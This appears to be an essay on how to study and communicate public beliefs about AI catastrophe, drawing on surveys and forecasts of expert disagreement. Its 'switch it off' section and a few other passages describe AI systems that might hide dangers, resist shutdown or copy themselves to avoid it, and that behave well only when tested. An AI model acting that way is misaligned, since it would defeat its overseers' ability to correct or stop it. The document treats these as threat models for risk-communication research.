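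Communicators can usually explain to the general public what might happen, how sure scientists are and who is trying to prevent it, without describing the methods. An expert baseline can do the same. For example, it can include an arrow from "access to materials" to "chance of an attack" without naming the materials.

People are harder to reassure without details. If someone believes that any amateur could make a deadly virus in a garage, an expert would have to list the obstacles to show her in detail why this is wrong, and a would-be attacker could use the same list. The expert may have to ask her to take the answer on trust. In Hart's 2013 poll, 69% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university scientists to manage the risks and benefits of new technology, but only 33% had that much in the federal government. The British participants wanted an independent regulator,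 which could check the details that the public doesn't see.

### Asking about something that has never happened

If researchers leave it to participants to bring up the possibility of a catastrophe, as the British organisers largely did, they can't tell whether people who don't mention a global epidemicoverlooked it or considered and dismissed it. If researchers mention the danger first, as Hart did in one sentence, many people will say it worries them, but that doesn't show they were worried before. Descriptions of cancer treatments and biofuels, like those Rook and colleagues used, avoid this problem but give people little reason to think about disasters.

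An interviewer could start with open questions and describe the extreme outcome only at the end. She would also need to ask how likely the person thinks that outcome is, and how small the chance would have to be for the research to be acceptable. Neither TNS-BMRB nor Hart reports asking that.

Hart's question about a ban was also too broad for a danger like mirror life because it covered all of synthetic biology. Someone might want research on new medicines to continue but want nobody to build mirror bacteria, which is roughly what Adamala and colleagues recommend. Hart would have counted that person among the 61% who wanted research to move forward.

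## What changes when people already use the technology, as they do AI?

Almost nobody who answered questions about carbon storage, nanotechnology or mirror bacteria had knowingly used any of them, whereas a large part of the public uses AI every week. Researchers can therefore ask open questions about AI without briefing people first. But people's experience is mostly of chatbots, programs that answer questions and write text, and worries about AI catastrophe (mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction) are largely about systems that no member of the public has used.

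### How many people use it?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In July it reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December it was reporting over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews, a Chinese news site that cites Bloomberg. The true number of people is probably lower, because OpenAI may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*).

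Rainie and Anderson surveyed 1,505 US adults in May for *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) and found that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that only about half used chatbots. Use may have grown between the two surveys, but the questions also differed, and people don't always know when they are using AI. Many of Pew's respondents had smartwatches or smart speakers with AI features but did not think of them as AI (The Next Web, 2026).

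Personal agents go further than chatbots because they act for the user. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, Dots, to people who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). In October, Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 20% of language-model users said they had built an agent, as did 36% of users under 30. Some of these agents may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions, so these figures don't measure how many people let AI spend their money.

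### What people picture and what they fear

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports the answers to a new Pew Research Center question about which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone picturing ChatGPT and someone picturing a film robot can give the same answer to a question about "AI" and mean quite different things by it.

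Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, published a much larger survey of fears. The polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms in November and December 2025. Job loss worried 64%, losing the ability to think for oneself 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority, but every harm worried at least a quarter. More people worried about criminals, terrorists or surveillance than about AI "going rogue", which must have worried between a quarter and a half. Much of that worry may have been mild, because Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

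Two people can both tick "going rogue" and have different ideas of how the harm would happen. One might imagine a robot that comes to hate humans, while the other might imagine companies handing over decisions to AI until nobody can take them back. A leaflet explaining that software doesn't feel hatred might help the first person but would be useless to the second.

Broad words cause similar trouble. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam said the public fears that AI will erode human abilities and that it is fundamentally uncontrollable. "Uncontrollable" might mean that engineers can't control the software, or that governments can't control the companies. The second reading is plausible, since only 15% of people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. An interviewer would have to ask a follow-up question to learn which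 one a person meant.

Open interviews come closer to the beliefs that a mental-models study needs. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries. A lawyer in Israel saves time by using AI to review contracts, but fears losing the ability to read without it. This is a complete causal story, which a researcher could draw as an arrow from handing over a task to losing the skill. A software engineer in South Korea pointed out that humanity has never dealt with anything smarter than itself. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't explain how a smarter machine would lead to disaster.

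Those interviews are poor evidence about the wider public, because everyone interviewed was already using Claude, and Anthropic chose which quotations to feature. But they suggest it would be a mistake to sort people into optimists and pessimists, since the same person usually felt both hope and alarm.

### Are people who use AI less worried?

People who already use AI are, on average, less worried about its harms. In Anthropic's American survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Similarly, 46% of daily users at work worried about losing the ability to think for themselves, compared with 62% of those who never used it there. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they were less worried than the general public about every harm the survey listed.

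It is much less clear that using AI made them less worried. Nearly two-thirds of these heavy users called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks this outlook probably explains their lower worry. Kahan and colleagues suspected something similar of people who already knew about nanotechnology. Some people may also avoid AI because it worries them, although 60% of the non-users in Pew's survey said they weren't interested.

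Education probably doesn't explain the gap in worry about jobs. People with more education worried more about job loss, and the heaviest users were more likely than others to have been to college. If Anthropic had compared users and non-users with the same education, the gap might well have been larger.

Americans overall have become more worried about AI as its use has spread. A Pew Research Center survey in June 2026 found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Using AI could still calm people, even though national concern has risen. If using it at work every day lowered the share who worry by 16 percentage points, and another tenth of the population started doing so, the national figure would fall by only 1.6 points, which a few alarming news stories could easily outweigh.

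Evidence about young people suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't always make people less worried about it. They are more likely than other users to have built an agent, yet *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. In Anthropic's economic research, people early in their careers were also much more likely than senior workers to express concern about losing work to AI. They may be more worried because they have more to lose, even if they have had plenty of practice with AI.

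All these figures compare different people, or the same country at different times. A randomised trial would be a better test. Researchers could give some non-users a chatbot subscription for a few months and ask all participants about their fears before and after. They should ask about catastrophe separately, because someone who stops worrying about her job after using a chatbot may still be as worried as before about an AI-designed weapon.

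### What does daily use teach?

Many people who use AI have had problems with it. Among Rainie and Anderson's users, 51% had given up on a particular chatbot because it performed badly, two-thirds checked answers against other sources, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 22% had felt manipulated. Unreliability also ranked high among the concerns of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Survey of 80,508 Users Reveals AI's Dual Perception*. Even so, 56% of Rainie and Anderson's users thought AI models were smarter than they themselves were.

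Most of what people learn from using AI has little to do with catastrophe. A user can catch a wrong date by looking it up, but she cannot see the same model helping a stranger plan an attack. If a system behaved well only while people were testing it, her own conversations would probably not reveal that. Feeling manipulated may be the most relevant experience, but she would have to notice the manipulation.

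Using AI may not teach people even about the risks they run themselves. Anthropic asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with a third of those who did not worry. The worried people who expected it made up about 11% of the whole sample and the unworried about 15%, so most people who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependence. Their lack of worry is weak evidence that they are safe, though they may be right, since missing a useful tool is different from losing the ability to think.

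Mobile phones are a closer precedent for AI than carbon storage or nanotechnology, because people used them every day while arguing about a hazard they could not see. Cousin and Siegrist (2010), in *Risk perception of mobile communication*, interviewed 16 Swiss experts, 16 laypeople and 15 opponents of phone masts. The experts thought radiation within international limits was not a problem, while some people living near a planned mast feared serious harm to their health.

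Both lay groups were unaware that a phone transmits more strongly when the nearest mast is far away. People who succeed in moving a mast out of their neighbourhood may therefore get more radiation from their own phones. They could not have learned this from making calls, because a phone feels the same whether the mast is near or far. The interviewees also had misconceptions about regulation and about how science works, distrusted the organisations responsible, and disliked the way masts were sited.

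An explanation aimed at the gap did help. In *The impact of specific information provision on base station siting preferences*, Cousin, Dohle and Siegrist (2011) gave people a booklet and then asked them to choose sites for masts. People who read the booklet could find sites that would expose phone users to less radiation.

AI researchers could interview opponents as a separate group, as Cousin and Siegrist did, and could add heavy users and people who refuse to use AI. Their study is less helpful on the hazard itself. They asked about radiation from phones and masts already in use, and could compare people's answers with those of experts who largely agreed. With AI, even someone who knows exactly how today's chatbots work has to guess what a much more capable system would do.

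### The same present and different futures

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the public's guesses about the future with those of people who build the technology. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about what would come next:

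| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The last row suggests that the two groups have had different experiences even of today's AI. Staff at Anthropic work with the most advanced models every day, and much of their work may suit AI unusually well. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email could agree with them about which tasks AI can do but have seen much less of how it can change a working day.

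The survey method affects the exact figures on Nobel-level discovery, but the gap is too large for the method to account for it. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but could not choose "don't know". When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a rise of five points in a month, so researchers who interview people about AI may find their results out of date before they print the leaflet.

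The AI company's staff are not a neutral standard for judging the public, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and their employer benefits if others expect it too. They may still be right, since they see more of the technology than outsiders do. The question was also about ability rather than danger, and a person can expect AI to win a Nobel Prize and to be perfectly safe.

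The most useful result for a mental-models study is that, among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. In an influence diagram, they would draw the same arrow from AI's abilities to unemployment but disagree about how capable AI will become. Most readers of a leaflet explaining that capable AI could replace workers would therefore already believe it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) similarly reports that Americans expect AI to help the economy grow without creating jobs.

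The same may not be true of catastrophe. People can easily imagine a capable machine taking someone's job, and they have watched earlier machines replace workers, but they have never watched one escape human control. Some people might accept that AI will outperform scientists and still see no way for it to hurt anyone, in which case their mental model would lack the link between capability and harm.

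### Has AI become a party issue?

In late 2025, opinion on AI mostly had not split along party lines. Anthropic found that 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss, and that 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. By contrast, Buck and colleagues found a 31-point gap between the parties on research into solar geoengineering. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but it doesn't seem to have hidden bad news, since it also reported that people trusted AI companies less than any other institution on its list.

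Values may still matter despite the small gaps. In the nanotechnology experiment, readers divided by values but not significantly by party, so researchers would have to measure values directly to find out whether the same is true of AI. People who agree about jobs and regulation may still disagree about extinction, which some may regard as science fiction and others as the main reason to regulate.

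The survey is also a year old. If the parties adopt opposing positions on AI, voters may start to follow their party, as participants did in the experiments by Druckman and colleagues. Researchers who want to record what people believe before that happens should do so soon.

### Interviewing people about systems they have not used

Researchers no longer need to explain AI before asking about it. They can return to the standard opening, such as "tell us about the dangers of AI, if you think there are any", and be sure that the first answers did not come from a briefing. People may still need a briefing later in the interview, on a specific danger they have never heard of. Researchers should also recruit people who don't use AI, who still made up about half of American adults in Pew's survey.

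People may answer questions about unfamiliar AI systems by thinking about the product they already use, which creates a new difficulty for mental-models studies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, describe AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Someone who has just seen a chatbot get a train time wrong may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, while someone impressed by its writing may conclude that it is about to take over. Both observations are correct, but neither shows what a more capable, less supervised system would do.

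This can also distort the scores. Suppose specialists have managed to agree on a baseline, and an interviewee names ten links. Six are about chatbots, and the baseline supports them all. Four are about AI that acts without supervision, and the baseline supports only one. Her overall accuracy is 70%, but it is only 25% for AI that acts without supervision, which matters most to a communication about catastrophe. The researchers should therefore report a separate score for each kind of AI.

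Interviewers can find out where a belief comes from by asking what the person is picturing, whether she has used anything like it, and how the AI she fears (or doesn't fear) would differ from what she has used. People who use personal agents may be able to say more in answer to these questions. Someone whose agent has bought the wrong flight has experienced AI acting on a misunderstanding, although she could probably undo that mistake by cancelling the ticket.

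The follow-up survey can test how much people's experience with chatbots affects their judgment of future AI. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would describe their latest experience with a chatbot before answering questions about catastrophe, and the other half would do so afterwards. If the first group saw much more or much less danger than the second, the researchers would know that some of what they had recorded as beliefs about future AI was a reaction to the chatbot.

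## What could serve as the expert baseline for AI catastrophe?

Researchers can ask people about AI without briefing them first, but they need an expert account to compare the answers with, and specialists do not agree on one. Some give AI at least a one in five chance of destroying civilisation this century, and others about one in a thousand. None of the compromises researchers made for carbon storage, nanotechnology or nuclear waste would work for AI unchanged. The best baseline available now is probably a dated diagram that records which experts accept each arrow and gives no overall probability of disaster.

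### How far apart are the experts?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

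Two surveys from 2026 give newer figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers 59 people gave in February before a summit on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers a panel of AI experts gave in May and June.

| Experts | Outcome they judged | Median chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | 20% |
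| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 25% |
| Expert panel, June 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2% |
| Expert panel, June 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different outcomes. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would count only in the third row. An AI-caused epidemic that killed a billion people, after which the rest recovered, would count only in the last two rows. Those two rows come from the same experts, who gave one answer for a world where AI is only a capable assistant and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

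People also interpret the same terms differently. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans as we know them were gone but human preferences still had a major influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that there is no standard method for estimating such probabilities.

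Choosing one expert would not remove the uncertainty. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose questions were mostly about AI progress, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

### Amounts, causes and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on a popular podcast. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, producing thousands of pairs, and looked for the premises where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

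One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that countermeasures can keep up, but Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Pessimists on the podcast generally feared that AI would end up with goals that have no place for humans. Optimists answered that AI will lack the drives that evolution gave animals because engineers design it.

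The 11% for values may be too low. Speakers left over 40% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. One podcast host had also chosen all the guests. Definitions can contain value judgments too. For example, it is mostly a question of values rather than causes whether it would be a catastrophe for humanity to deliberately hand over control to an AI successor that shared many of its values.

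Much of the gap between the two groups in the 2023 project was about timing. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a halving of the population, the median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. For the disagreement about timing, both groups could use the same influence diagram with different dates.

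The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These differences would change the arrows. Their disagreement about what counts as good evidence can't be drawn as an arrow, but it affects which arrows people are willing to draw. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

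Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and described two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. These camps are tendencies more than separate groups. Of the experts surveyed, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The survey was small and had a response rate of about 10%.

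### Trying the earlier compromises on AI

Each of the substitutes from the earlier cases would lead researchers to correct different beliefs:

| Baseline | What it would include | What it would leave out | What would count as a lay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only arrows that all experts accept | Faster progress → less time to adapt → more risk | AI that resists human control | "AI might stop us from shutting it down" |
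| Every arrow that any expert defends | Both "AI will develop drives" and "AI will have no drives" | Very little | Almost nothing |
| One diagram for each camp | Each camp's full story | Experts who fit neither camp | Different beliefs in each diagram |
| A structure to fill in later | Open questions, such as whether AI will have goals of its own | The answers | Perhaps certainty in either direction |
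| A small hand-picked panel | Whatever its members accept | Critics whom nobody invited | Disagreement with the panel |
| A comparison of policies | What each policy would require and might achieve | Most of how a catastrophe would happen | Misunderstanding a policy |

A leaflet based only on the arrows that everyone accepts would cover ordinary AI disasters well but omit loss of control, the subject on which people most need to know where experts stand. Optimists and pessimists on the June panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. The panel also judged the chance that AI would, by 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event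 to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. On these disasters, researchers have something close to a shared expert view, and the public sees less danger than the experts do.

Including every expert's arrows in the baseline would make the scores useless. Koçak and colleagues found 38 causal stories on one side of the existential-risk debate and 32 on the other. Someone who could explain five of these 70 would score 7% for completeness. She could also contradict herself without losing marks for accuracy, because some expert would defend each of the conflicting claims.

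Separate diagrams are better, since each would describe a position that somebody holds, but two may not be enough. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. In that case, the AI may do exactly what its owner tells it. A person can therefore see AI as a controllable tool and still expect a catastrophe, and neither a "worried" diagram about runaway machines nor a "sceptical" one would include this view.

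Kara Morgan's framework for nanotechnology left gaps for toxicologists to fill, and several groups have built comparable frameworks for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried "conditional trees", which break the risk into branching forecasting questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models pathways to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of doom into four components and finds values for them that would match the estimates of named experts, which range from 0% to nearly 100%.

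Splitting the number up helps because opposite beliefs can produce the same total. In an invented example, one expert thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build superhuman AI this century and a 50% chance that it would then escape control. Another is certain that someone will build it but puts the chance of escape at 5%. Both arrive at 5%, but good news about control would reassure the first expert, while slow progress would reassure the second only if it stopped the technology altogether.

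The gaps in an AI structure may stay open for a long time. In the 2023 project, participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

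A small panel is the riskiest choice. Five people from the February summit would produce very different diagrams from five in the sceptical group, and someone outside the field might take either set for a reasonable sample of experts. One commenter on the summit survey estimated that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser defended the results but accepted that the event had selected for certain views. Researchers should not treat a majority view on such a panel as a finding, as with the solar geoengineering experts.

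Comparing policies, as the Pittsburgh team compared power plants, would focus attention on what people could do rather than on who is right. One sceptic in the 2023 project saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high. People who agree could compare policies without first settling the probability. But the Pittsburgh sheets relied on engineers who could estimate what a plant would cost and emit. Nobody can say with similar confidence what a pause in AI development would cost, or whether it would make the world safer or let a less careful developer take the lead. Sheets for AI would have to show the experts' disagreement where the Pittsburgh sheets had numbers.

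The best baseline for a study of AI catastrophe is probably the sorting suggested earlier for leaflets, with a note on each arrow listing which experts accept it. Researchers could drop any arrow that isn't relevant to a decision readers might face.

### "They would just switch it off"

Suppose an interviewee says that if an AI system became dangerous, the company would simply switch it off. Her remark contains several beliefs. Here is how coders might mark them against a simple diagram for each of Field's camps, assuming a future system much more capable than today's that runs only on the company's own computers:

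| What she is assuming | "Tool" diagram | "Agent" diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The company would notice the danger in time | Supported | Unsupported, because the system might hide it |
| The company would choose to act | Supported | Supported |
| The system would not prevent it | Supported | Unsupported, because it has a reason to stay on |
| No copy would be running elsewhere | Supported | Unsupported, because it might have copied itself |

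Her accuracy is 100% on one diagram and 25% on the other. The "agent" camp relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. It would not need to fear death or hate anyone. The "tool" camp replies that AI will have no goals of its own, and so no such reason.

Both diagrams assume that the company would choose to act, which may be their weakest assumption. The company might hold back because hospitals and businesses depend on the system and a rival is ready to take its customers. Researchers who build a baseline entirely from arguments about the nature of AI could miss this possibility, just as diagrams of leaking canisters left out the public's doubts about the people in charge of nuclear waste.

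In Field's survey, 35% of experts agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The survey included only about eight safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The word "always" also makes the statement easy to reject, even for someone who thinks a shutdown would usually work.

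Some of the experts who agreed that people could always turn AI off may not have known the counterargument. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting it. But people who already worry about control may also be the ones who read about it. And unfamiliarity can't explain the whole dispute, because the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it, could summarise the other side's arguments well, and remained sceptical. Still, the chance that some experts don't know the counterargument is another reason to show them the other side's arrows before coding anything.

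A fair passage in a leaflet might read:

> A company can shut down an AI system that runs only on its own computers. If it has let people download the system, it cannot shut down their copies. Experts disagree about future systems that are far more capable than today's. Some expect AI to remain a tool with no aims of its own, and so no reason to resist. Others expect that a system with almost any goal would try to stay on, and that it might hide its plans or copy itself to other computers. An off switch also helps only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to use it. (December 2026)

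The correction about downloaded copies, which neither camp disputes, is the most useful one here. A member of each camp should review the wording, and the usual test on lay readers should check whether they take "no reason to resist" to mean that AI is safe.

### Why the baseline needs a date

Expert views of AI can change within months, whereas the physics of radon did not change while researchers were interviewing householders about it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had also underestimated progress in his own forecasts.

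The record is less one-sided on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The clear miss was on a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

Faster progress than expected should affect anyone whose estimate depends on speed, though it does not show that the worried camp is right about danger. Someone who accepts both of the June panel's median forecasts, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities would have an overall estimate of 6% if she thought them equally likely. If a year of surprises persuaded her that rapid progress was 75% likely, her estimate would rise to 8%, even though her beliefs about the causes of catastrophe had not changed.

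Forecasts can go out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that closed on 11 May 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR had already reported that a model could do so on tasks of just over three hours.

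Experts also revise their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks when named forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Todd was the only one to move his date closer during 2025, but everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 did so. A communicator who updated a leaflet only at the end of 2025 would have recorded unusually late forecasts.

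Broader judgments seem to change more slowly. When 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Researchers could therefore review the baseline's arrows once a year, and its forecasts and claims about AI's capabilities every three months. They should also agree in advance on events that would trigger an immediate review, such as a finding that a system had copied itself and avoided shutdown.

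Revising a baseline on schedule takes staff and money. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from a group that intends to revise its forecasts regularly. It is labeled "Q2.5" because the second-quarter update was late, partly due to the group's work on other publications. If the baseline changes during a study, coders should score each interview against the version that was current on the day of the interview. Otherwise an interviewee could lose marks for not knowing something that experts learned only later.

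### What happens when people hear that experts disagree?

Being open about expert disagreement may have drawbacks. Gustafson and Rice reviewed experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020). When communicators told people that scientists disagreed, the effects on outcomes such as trust and belief were mostly negative. When they gave a numerical range of error, the effects were mostly neutral or positive.

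A communicator would mislead readers by saying that experts put the risk of AI catastrophe between 0.12% and 20%. The range would suggest that the estimates differ because of measurement error, when in fact the experts disagree about how AI will behave. Readers might also settle on 10% as a sensible middle, which is neither group's view.

*Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), an interview study with 31 people in New Zealand, cites earlier research that found admitting uncertainty can build trust but can also give people grounds to dismiss a message. Its lay participants focused on control and safety, while the scientists talked about formal models of risk and likelihood. If lay people think about AI the same way, they may learn little from hearing that experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe, and more from hearing who could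 stop a dangerous system and what might prevent one.

Results from other subjects may not carry over to AI, where experts already argue in public. Someone who reads a leaflet written with confidence and then hears a famous scientist contradict it may trust the next leaflet less. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the worried camp's account, the sceptics' account, or a text that sets out what the camps agree on before describing the dispute. A week later, half of each group would hear from an expert who disagreed with what they had read. The researchers would then ask everyone how much they trusted the source, what they believed about each disputed arrow and what they wanted governments to do. As with any briefing, they should report the results by people's values as well as overall.

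### Is it too early for any baseline?

A critic could say that a mental-models study of AI catastrophe would be advocacy, because nobody is yet entitled to call a layperson's beliefs on the subject mistaken. The median estimates of two serious groups differ by a factor of more than 160, and no one has a track record of predicting the end of civilisation. Many specialists work for companies that sell AI, and others joined the field because they were already alarmed. Several of the disputed causal links concern politics, where technical experts may have no special insight.

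This objection is strong against scoring people on one camp's diagram or publishing a single probability as the expert answer, but weaker against the method as a whole. In Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a process in which researchers bring in scientists with the missing expertise when interviews expose a gap, and update their messages as evidence changes. They want communicators to inform decisions without slanting the facts to favour a policy. A provisional baseline fits that process, provided readers can see who built it and what its builders disagreed about.

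As with solar geoengineering, waiting for experts to agree would not keep AI catastrophe out of public discussion. Even without full agreement, researchers can identify errors worth correcting, such as the belief that a company can switch off copies of a system it has let others download.
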